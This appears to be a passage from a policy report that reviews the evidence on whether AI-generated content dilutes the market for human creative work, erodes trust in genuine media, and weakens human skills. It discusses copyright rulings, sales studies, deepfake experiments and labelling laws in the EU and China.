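| Who bears the burden? | The government, or the seller under the strong version | The agency that proposes the rule | The government must show an interference with a right | The government |
| What must it show? | A serious risk that is more than conjecture, and a proportionate response | Benefits that justify the costs | That a practice interferes with a recognized right without enough justification | A real problem and a law that fits it; under strict scrutiny, also that narrower means would fail |
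| What counts as evidence? | Scientific studies, including studies of single steps in a mechanism | Estimates of costs and benefits, and break-even figures | Facts about what the practice does and to whom | Legislative findings, expert testimony and studies; sometimes common sense about a familiar harm |
| What if evidence is missing? | The government may act provisionally and keep looking; under the strong version, the product stays off the market | The agency may use judgment, but a court may overturn a poorly supported rule | The rule can stand without a figure for total damage, but not without an interference | The rule usually fails |

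## Has AI-generated work diluted the market for human work?

AI has greatly increased the number of books and images on sale, but researchers have not yet established that it has reduced what human authors earn. The best study of book sales found a pattern consistent with dilution, but the pattern could have other causes. The evidence is stronger for stock images, where human production fell after AI images arrived. Judges also disagree about whether copyright law should count such losses at all, which is a legal question that sales data cannot resolve.

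### How dilution would work

Suppose a company trains a language model on thousands of human-written romance novels. People use the model to write new romances at almost no cost. Some readers buy these instead of human-written ones, or never find the human-written ones among so many titles. Human authors earn less, so some write fewer books or stop writing. The AI novels don't have to copy anyone's sentences, so selling them may be legal.

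AI novels may not reduce sales of human-written books. Readers may want a particular author, or cheap AI novels may appeal mostly to people who would not have bought another book. Even if authors earn less, they may keep writing.

Human musicians can lose money even if no listener switches from their songs to AI-generated ones. Streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to each song's share of streams. Suppose a service pays $1 million a month for 100 million streams of human songs, or one cent per stream. If AI songs add 5 million streams while the pool and the number of human streams stay the same, the payment falls to about 0.95 cents per stream, and human musicians lose nearly 5% of their income from the service.

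The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) gives the real example of a man charged with earning more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. Other musicians on the streaming services received less as a result. But that loss came from fake listening, and AI was used to make the songs cheaply.

### From the Copyright Office to the courts

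Developers copy books to train models on them, and American law usually forbids copying a whole book without permission. Their main defence is fair use, which allows some unauthorized copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. Dilution concerns the fourth factor. A developer that loses on fair use can usually continue if it pays for a licence, so the rule at stake is closer to a fee than a ban.

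The Copyright Office acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory" but thought judges should count it, because the statute covers any effect on the potential market. It predicted that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training. To support this, it cited the streaming case and comments from publishers, musicians and writers, but no study of sales.

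On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors in northern California. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which may also lead to many competing books. Lawyers interpret his reasoning differently. Bruni's *Training on Trial* says Alsup found the theory too speculative, which would mean that better evidence could revive it. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says he held that copyright doesn't recognize competition from non-infringing works as a harm, in which case no evidence would help. Alsup's own words support the law firm's reading, since he wrote that this was not "the kind of competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act."

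Two days later, Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, said the schoolchildren comparison didn't fit in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria thought plaintiffs would often win such cases by showing dilution, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works. He expected little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but worried that AI books might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

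The authors lost anyway. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and their only support for it was an expert's brief discussion of press reports about AI books on Amazon. Chhabria listed what they had left unanswered:

- whether Llama could write such books, or soon would
- whether those books competed with the authors' own, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir
- how many sales the competition took away
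- how much smaller the threat would be if developers could not copy the authors' books

Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales soon afterwards. This is weak evidence because a short study of one model would probably miss a slow loss. But the authors had no sales evidence to counter it. Fair use is a defence, so Meta had the burden of proof, yet Chhabria held that once Meta had offered some evidence of no harm, the authors had to respond with evidence of their own.

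In September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) calls this the first federal appellate decision on AI training. Ross trained a legal search engine on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, considers the ruling a bad sign for companies like OpenAI. But the ruling provides little evidence about dilution, because Ross was building a direct rival to the product it copied from. Thomson Reuters could point to one competitor in one market and did not have to show that a mass of lawful works was reducing demand.

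### The OpenAI litigation

The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of lawsuits by authors, *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and he had not ruled by mid-November. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that on November 6 he agreed to accept 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups outside the case. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and 8 support neither, and that at least 44 discuss dilution.

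The dispute over dilution has produced more argument than evidence. OpenAI (2026) maintains that its training did not harm the market for the plaintiffs' books. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes its claim that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, or seven in ten million, reproduced text from those books. If the figure is right, hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to read them for free. But dilution involves new books that copy nothing, so the figure does not measure it. On the other side, a brief from labour unions quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre fiction authors worry about losing their place on Amazon. That prediction makes dilution more plausible, but it is not evidence of lost sales.

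Electron Libre's *AI and copyright* explains that each side also tried to exclude the other's experts on competition from AI content. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that on October 6 Stein struck a late addition to the evidence of Michael Lasinski, the authors' expert, and barred the authors from relying on a study of market dilution. His order was a single paragraph, so it should count for little in judging the study.

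The authors may have an easier task in New York than they did in California. The appeals court that covers New York has held that copyright owners may have to identify the relevant market but need not present their own sales data. However, that case concerned a website that let people download identical copies of books for free, so the harm was obvious. A judge could infer harm from dilution only by assuming that people use the defendant's model to write competing books, that readers buy those books instead of the plaintiffs', and that training on copyrighted books makes the model meaningfully better at writing such books.

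### More books on sale

Economists have established that far more books are being published. The NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that Amazon added about 120,000 e-books a month in late 2022 and about 300,000 in late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles and found that the share with AI text rose from roughly zero in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025.

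AI-generated books do not necessarily take sales from human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much people used each book from the number of ratings it had received by April 2026. AI books were typically used much less than human-written books, whose number and use remained stable. Authors who had published before language models arrived released more books after 2023. The May 2026 version of the paper puts readers' gain from the extra choice at about 7% in 2025, and a later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls it modest.

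These results are evidence that the final step of the mechanism, in which people write fewer works, has not happened so far. They are less informative about income, because ratings don't measure what authors earn and an author might publish more books because each one earns less.

### Did human authors sell less?

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels through an AI detector and matched the results to daily sales data. The novels were released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The table shows how sales and revenue were divided, from any advance orders to 90 days after release.

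| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

AI-heavy books sell below average, but their share of all copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in mid-2026. One of them earned $643,000 in a year.

The paper's most striking numbers are its least useful, because the sample contains nothing published before January 2023 and so growth is measured from very few books. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Copies sold grew 7.3-fold, and books without AI text still had roughly 60% of sales at the end, so their sales rose more than fourfold. That increase reflects the same low starting point and is not evidence that AI quadrupled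 the demand for human writing.

A fairer comparison uses revenue from the first 90 days after release. Among books with no AI text that sold at least one copy, average revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genre groups. This average excludes AI books, so they cannot have pulled it down directly. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where average revenue rose by 35%. AI had spread to that group last and least, as one would expect if dilution caused the declines in the other groups.

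Other explanations are possible. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and fell only afterwards. Without figures from before 2023, nobody can tell whether the later fall was unusual. Fantasy may also have done well for reasons unrelated to AI, and a single exception is too little evidence to rule that out.

The group of human-written books may have changed too. If successful authors started using AI, their books left the group and its average fell, even if no author lost readers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors were more likely to adopt AI, which would raise the average, but that better authors were also using it by 2025. Some books counted as human-written may be AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced. If the detector missed more AI books in 2025 than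 in 2023, and those books sold badly, human authors would appear to earn less than they actually did.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the books in their sample. Books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places when AI-heavy books were rare in a genre, and 63% when they were common. The difference is partly arithmetic, because the number of places is fixed and a successful newcomer pushes another book out even if that book sells as many copies as before.

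Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. Their sales data came from one of the five largest publishers, under an agreement that prevents them from releasing it, so outsiders cannot check the raw figures. Publishers have an interest in this dispute, though nothing suggests that this one influenced the result. The study makes dilution in self-published fiction seem more likely than the mechanism alone did. It does not establish how much of the fall in revenue AI caused, or cover the well-known novelists who are suing OpenAI.

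### Images and music

The evidence on images comes from a better-designed study. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online marketplace before and after it began to allow labelled AI images. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in a group affected less or not at all. If demand for all images had fallen for some other reason, it should have fallen in both groups.

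Goldberg and Lam found that AI images crowded out the production of other images, but that the images on sale and the images people bought became better and more varied. Artists can therefore lose work while customers gain, and a full cost-benefit analysis would count both effects.

Reimers and Waldfogel mention two related studies. In one, established artists who drew in anime and manga styles produced less after image generators appeared. In the other, contributors to a stock-image site produced less once they learned that AI companies were training on their work. Those contributors were protesting or taking a precaution, which they could have done even if no AI image ever competed with theirs.

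A fall in production doesn't necessarily mean a fall in income, because some artists may have moved to other work or begun making AI images themselves. These data also come only from stock-image sites, which keep records that much of the art world does not, and so don't include illustrators' lost commissions.

For music, the Copyright Office relied on complaints and individual cases. For example, it noted that record companies suing the AI music company Suno alleged that some of Suno's output had been streamed more than 2 million times. That shows people can come across AI songs on the main services, but not how much money human musicians lost.

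### What a convincing test would compare

A better study of books would follow the same human authors from several years before ChatGPT's release. It would compare authors in genres or languages where AI books became common with authors in those where AI books stayed rare. It would measure each author's total income, since revenue per title can fall just because people publish more titles. It would also check whether the authors wrote less.

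A large online bookshop could measure how AI books affect human authors' sales by hiding AI-heavy books from a random sample of customers for six months. Suppose those customers spent an average of $50 on human-written books, while the other customers spent $48 on them and $10 on AI books. AI books would then have reduced human authors' sales by 4%. Only $2 of each $10 spent on AI books would have come from human authors' sales, and the rest would be additional spending. Amazon is well placed to run this experiment because it requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content, though it does not pass the information on to buyers. In Justice Scalia's terms, this evidence is not "unobtainable," but the authors who need it in court cannot run the experiment themselves.

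Even that experiment would not answer Chhabria's last question. In a copyright case, he wrote, the right comparison is with a world where language models exist but nobody had trained them on copyrighted books. Suppose models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have reduced human authors' sales by 3%. The copying would then account for only one percentage point of the 4% loss.

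Chhabria thought training on books made models considerably better writers, and an experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) is consistent with this. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that rare phrases from existing books made up more of the 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels (45%) than of the 50 top-earning human-written ones (38%). But neither finding measures how many sales a model would have taken without the copying.

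### Should copyright count the loss?

Even if everyone accepted that training on copyrighted books had reduced human authors' sales by 4%, they could still disagree about whether the developers should have to pay.

Critics of the dilution theory say copyright protects an author's words, not her share of the market. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors who want their work read widely, describes dilution as "ordinary competition" in its brief. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing romances off the market. The R Street Institute's *Copyright, AI Training, and Innovation* argues that training builds a tool and does not replace the books.

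Law professor Christopher Yoo proposes a more precise test in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). A loss would count if it came from an author's protected expression or from a market that copyright reserves to her, but not if readers left because another book offered the same genre, facts or general style. Yoo thinks scale can make a recognized injury worse but cannot turn lawful competition into an injury. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag also considers copyright a poor fit for "speculative collective harms," but leaves room for some claims of indirect substitution.

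Publishers and other copyright owners answer that copyright exists to encourage people to create. The Association of American Publishers warns that its members may lose revenue and visibility to AI books built on their own works. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the Copyright Office that the harm often falls on a creator's whole body of work, or on the wider market, and weakens the incentive to create. Chhabria argued more simply that if someone buys an AI romance instead of a human-written one, the AI book has replaced the human one, whether or not it copied any sentences.

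The disagreement about the purpose of copyright also affects what evidence matters. If copyright protects only expression, studies of total sales are mostly irrelevant, and researchers should look for AI books that succeed because they reuse an author's protected writing. If it exists to encourage new work, lost income matters mainly because it may lead people to write less. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that established authors are publishing more is then a real problem for the theory, although people may take years to give up writing.

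A ruling for the authors would also have drawbacks. In a filing in the New York case, the United States (2026) argues that licence fees might leave only the largest technology companies able to compete. Chhabria was unpersuaded by a stronger claim, that paying for books would halt the technology, because companies that expect to earn billions from it can afford to pay. His answer is less convincing for small developers, and a judge weighing the two harms would need evidence about licence prices as well as book sales.

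### The precedent in trademark law

American trademark law already recognizes a different harm called dilution. A company can dilute a famous trademark by using a similar name in a way that weakens the link between the trademark and its owner, even if no customer confuses the two companies. Like the dilution of a market by AI-generated work, this harm is gradual and hard to measure.

In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003), the company behind Victoria's Secret had sued a small Kentucky shop called Victor's Little Secret. Its main evidence came from an army officer who was offended that the shop's advertisement made him think of Victoria's Secret, but whose opinion of that brand had not changed. The Supreme Court held that the law required proof of actual dilution. Trademark owners objected that consumer surveys were expensive and often unreliable, but the Court replied that proof was still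 required even if it was difficult to obtain.

Congress disagreed, and in 2006 it changed the law so that a trademark owner need only show that dilution is likely. The Kentucky shop eventually lost under the new standard. Judges now decide whether a name is likely to blur a famous one by considering factors such as how similar the names are and how well known the older one is, none of which measures damage.

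In some laboratory studies, people took slightly longer to connect a famous brand with its products after seeing another company use a similar name, which seemed to show that blurring was real. In *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and the Lab* (2019), Barton Beebe and three colleagues tested this method and found that it did not provide reliable evidence of dilution. By then, judges had been applying the lower standard for more than a decade.

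Copyright law already resembles trademark law after 2006, since the fourth fair use factor covers a work's potential market and Chhabria would have accepted evidence that harm was likely. This lower threshold is reasonable for a slow harm if judges still require evidence of the harm itself. A judge who treated the number of AI books on Amazon as proof of lost sales would repeat the mistake in trademark law, where courts accept similarity and fame as proof of damage that nobody has measured.

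## Does AI-generated content erode trust?

In recent tests, people failed to spot nearly half of AI-generated videos, and experiments suggest that thinking about AI fakes makes people slightly less trusting. But researchers have not established that AI content has reduced trust in genuine news outside experiments, and a decline in trust could have several other causes.

People who worry about AI and trust may mean any of three harms: viewers may believe fakes, they may stop believing genuine material, or public figures may escape blame by dismissing genuine evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend"). Evidence for one of these harms can count against another. Viewers who doubt every video are hard to fool with a fake. If they instead believe every video, a politician can't escape blame by telling them a genuine one is fake.

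### Do people believe fakes?

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent five-second clips of someone speaking, some real and the rest made by seven recent video generators. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI videos and 76.0% of the real ones. On two other collections of deepfakes, they correctly identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

Viewers also called about a quarter of the real clips fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found a similar rate for real crisis videos, 22.8% of judgments, though only 20 people took part. These results don't show that trust has fallen, because nobody ran the same test ten years ago and people who expect fakes will look for them. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports a bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but its averages imply that viewers called slightly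 fewer than half of the videos AI-generated, when exactly half were.

Outside detection tests, people judge a recording by more than how real it seems. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a tweet about Sudan's army chief that included an AI-generated recording. About 10% of the comments mentioned AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. Commenters mostly accepted or rejected the tweet according to their politics. Better fakes may therefore change fewer minds than detection tests suggest, at least among people who comment.

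A fake can also do damage even when viewers recognize it as fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. One fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine videos but still thought worse of the politicians. Most of the damage faded within a week. Fact-checks reduced belief in the fakes but did not repair the politicians' reputations. This is some evidence against the California deepfake ruling's suggestion that fact-checking might be enough.

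### Do people stop believing genuine material?

An early experiment, published in 2020, used a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele and an AI tool made Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump. Researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain either a short clip of the fake Obama or the full video, which reveals that he is fake. 16% of participants believed that Obama had said it, and the clips fooled no more people than the full video did. But 35% to 37% of those who saw a clip were unsure whether he had said it, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had trusted it beforehand.

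The researchers concluded that deepfakes can reduce trust by making people uncertain, but the estimated effect was only 0.015 points on a four-point scale. They randomly assigned the videos but not how uncertain people felt, so something else may explain why unsure people were less trusting. Every participant also saw some version of the video, so the version that revealed the fake may have reassured people more than the other version disturbed them.

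*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in early 2025 at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. It randomly assigned 17,199 readers to one of two quizzes. One asked which pictures AI had generated, and the other asked where some real pictures came from. Readers answered 28% of the questions correctly in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

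The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the usual distance between one person's answer and the average). It reduced trust in news outlets and social networks by about 0.05 standard deviations. Campante and colleagues had estimated this fall at 0.1 in the 2025 version of their paper. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later. Readers may value a newspaper more when they trust other sources even less.

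This is good evidence that reminding people about AI fakes can lower their trust a little. It does not show what happens when people come across fakes in the news, and 94% of the participants already subscribed to a respected newspaper. The effect may not last, since a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no detectable effect on concern or trust.

### Why surveys cannot settle the cause

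Trust in news was already declining in many countries by 2018, years before ChatGPT. If it continues to fall, AI may be responsible, but so may political polarization, newspaper closures or whatever caused the earlier decline. A steady average could also hide an effect, if AI reduced trust while something else raised it.

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, could show whether people who see more AI content later lose more trust than others do. The order matters because people who have already stopped trusting newspapers may turn to sources with more AI content.

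Researchers could learn more if a new tool reached some places before others. Suppose a social network introduced a video generator in half its regions a year before the rest. If belief in a set of genuine photographs fell from 70% to 64% in those regions and from 70% to 68% elsewhere, the generator would be a likely cause of the extra four-point drop, provided the network chose the early regions for reasons unrelated to trust, ideally at random.

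Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence because countries also differ in their politics and press. A country that requires labels may also differ from its neighbours in how much it regulates news, so a difference in trust might have little to do with labels. Comparing changes over time in similar countries would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### The liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real politician making embarrassing remarks. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or accused opponents of a smear.

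For written stories, the two replies increased support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with no reply. In one experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. For videos, the replies did not raise support in three of four tests. The exception was an accusation against opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations just after the 2022 elections. The replies had no clear effect on trust in the media.

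These results show that a liar can benefit, but they provide little evidence about AI's contribution. People could invent written stories long before language models existed, and calling something fake worked about as well as a simple denial. AI would matter most if it made people doubt video. Schiff and colleagues found only limited signs of that, although the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments.

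Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on average. They were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

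The two results do not necessarily conflict. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of videos with silence, whereas a politician who apologizes admits the offence. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.2 points came from people thinking the video was fake, so most of the difference may come from how badly people react to the admission. Both teams also collected their data before the generators that Shykula and colleagues tested were released. Now that people have seen much better fakes, a false claim that a real video is fake may be easier to believe, but neither experiment can show this.

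### Trust and accuracy

Some loss of trust is reasonable. If viewers fail to recognize nearly half of AI videos, they should be more careful about video than they were in 2015. Someone who wants a rule to protect trust therefore needs evidence about how accurately people judge content as well as how much they trust it.

Suppose a reader sees 50 genuine photographs and 50 fakes. The table shows how many she might believe before any help, after a general warning about AI, and after good training in recognizing fakes.

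| | Genuine photographs believed | Fakes believed | Level of trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 70% | 60% |
| After a warning | 30 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| After training | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% |

The warning and the training reduce her trust by the same amount, but only the training makes her more accurate. In ordinary life, the warning might make her less accurate, because most news photographs are genuine. If only five pictures in 100 were fake and she still believed the same share of each kind, the warning would reduce her accuracy from 78% to 60%.

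A campaign against fakes can cause the distrust it is meant to prevent, but careful design may avoid this. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, videos explaining how people could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney made participants call more news false, but did not make them better at telling true from false. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans. The training improved people's ability to distinguish real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in the real ones.

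### What AI labels do to belief

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14, while a label saying that someone had manipulated the content reduced it by 0.27. Every image was misleading, so the experiments could not show whether labels also make people doubt true claims.

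Labeling content as AI-generated can reduce trust in it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. People rated the same article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale if it was labeled as written by ChatGPT. The label did not make them more worried about misinformation in general, so the loss of trust seemed limited to the article.

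*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for judging a labelling rule, because the experiment varied both the image and the claim. The researchers showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Only some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels.

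| Claim and image | Effect of labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | People believed it less |
| True claim, AI image | People believed it less |
| False claim, human-made image | People believed it more |
| True claim, human-made image | No detectable change |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Labels helped modestly with false claims, which participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the time when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones with labels, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The researchers had to write the true captions for the AI images themselves because they could not find enough real examples.

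### Labelling rules in the EU and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that sell generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. Organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must say so. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, and it requires the EU's AI Office to encourage codes of practice for carrying them out. Such codes matter because a label's wording can change its effect, as Wittenberg and colleagues found.

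In a passage that Höltervennhoff and colleagues quote, EU legislators wrote of "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes, civic discourse and electoral processes." They did not estimate how common these effects were or how much labels would reduce them. They could not have used the three labelling experiments above, which appeared after the Act became law in 2024. They had a plausible mechanism and chose a fairly mild rule, but they had little reason to be confident the rule would work.

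China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on AI content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark a file as suspected AI content if they find other signs that AI made it. The measures state general aims, such as protecting the public interest, but offer no data on the harm or whether labels reduce it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the measures as part of a wider campaign against harmful online content, including misinformation.

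A platform that labels suspected AI content may discredit a genuine photograph if it guesses wrongly. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, people continued to rely on labels even when a third of the posts had the wrong one. Leaving some AI images unlabelled also made people more likely to believe the false claims that came with them. Under either law, people who want to deceive have a reason to remove the label, and taking a screenshot removes some kinds of metadata.

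### Which steps of the labelling example have researchers observed?

Supporters of the bill to label AI-generated news images believe that readers see unlabelled AI images in the news, learn that such images can fool them, start to doubt genuine photographs, and then ignore or reject true reports. Researchers have observed readers learning that AI images can fool them, since the German readers did badly on the AI quiz and said it was hard. They have only partly observed readers starting to doubt genuine photographs. The quiz slightly lowered trust in news outlets, but Campante and colleagues did not ask whether readers believed particular photographs.

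The first step may be uncommon. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that most news agencies do not yet illustrate articles with realistic AI images. Readers may mostly see such images on social media, which the bill would not cover. None of these experiments tested the last step, in which readers ignore a true warning or deny a real event.

The evidence on whether labels restore trust in genuine photographs is more discouraging. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels did not lead people to believe more of the true claims that came with human-made images, but did lead them to believe more of the false ones. This side effect could make a labelling rule fail Steel's consistency condition. It may matter less in a newspaper, where false captions are rarer than on social media, and readers might learn over months what a label does and does not mean.

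The earlier threshold of 20% was based on the assumption that labels would avert 40% of the damage. None of these experiments has shown that labels make readers more willing to believe genuine photographs, so supporters of the bill now need evidence that labels work more than they need further evidence that people distrust what they see.

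## Does AI use degrade what people know and how they reason?

People who let AI solve problems for them tend to do worse when they later face similar problems alone, but students who use it as a tutor may learn more than they would without it. Researchers have mostly tested people minutes or weeks after they used AI, so they have not established that AI use causes a lasting loss of skill.

Epistemic degradation could happen in at least five ways:

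- AI does work that people would otherwise have learned from
- chatbots flatter people by agreeing with their mistakes
- people who consult the same few models end up with the same ideas
- someone who controls a popular chatbot uses it to persuade its users
- shared sources, such as question-and-answer sites and archives of scientific papers, lose contributors or fill up with poor material

Evidence for one of these harms is rarely evidence for another. For example, a chatbot that produces no persuasive content could still leave a student unable to do algebra.

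### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the first, Americans solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that had the answers, but they lost access to it without warning before the last three problems. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who worked alone throughout.

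That comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the early problems, and AI had helped weak participants avoid exclusion. They therefore ran a second trial that began with an unaided test. In this more credible trial, the gap among the 585 people they analysed shrank to a much less alarming six percentage points (71% against 77%).

The whole session took about 15 minutes, and the people without AI had just practised on 11 problems. The AI users may have missed that practice, which is different from losing a skill they already had. Participants who asked the AI for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so some other difference between them may explain the results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study of logic puzzles, has the same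 limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but they may have asked because they were already struggling.

Ordinary coursework also provides evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that students use for practice and placement tests. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who are less likely to use chatbots on their own.

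The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers that college students gave under supervision to randomly assigned questions. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. With that drop, a student who would have been right 70% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

When nobody was supervising, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85% instead. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use is likely to explain both changes. AI use is the best explanation for the unsupervised rise, but the supervised fall could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading skills after the pandemic, which would affect word problems more than graphs. The researchers also did not observe who used AI. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, though it is not clear which result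 would benefit the company.

A one-semester randomized trial of about 1,000 Turkish high school students makes AI a more plausible cause of weaker learning. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during mathematics practice, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version that guided students instead of giving them answers avoided most of the harm.

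Few studies have followed people for longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. The effect is substantial, but the trial was small and again concerned people learning something new. To show that AI erodes skills people already have, researchers would need to test experienced workers without AI, once before they adopt it and again a year or two later.

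### Can AI make people more knowledgeable?

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found, by contrast, that students learned more when they could use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those randomly allowed to use AI averaged 63.5% on an unaided test immediately afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%, and the AI group also wrote better essays without help.

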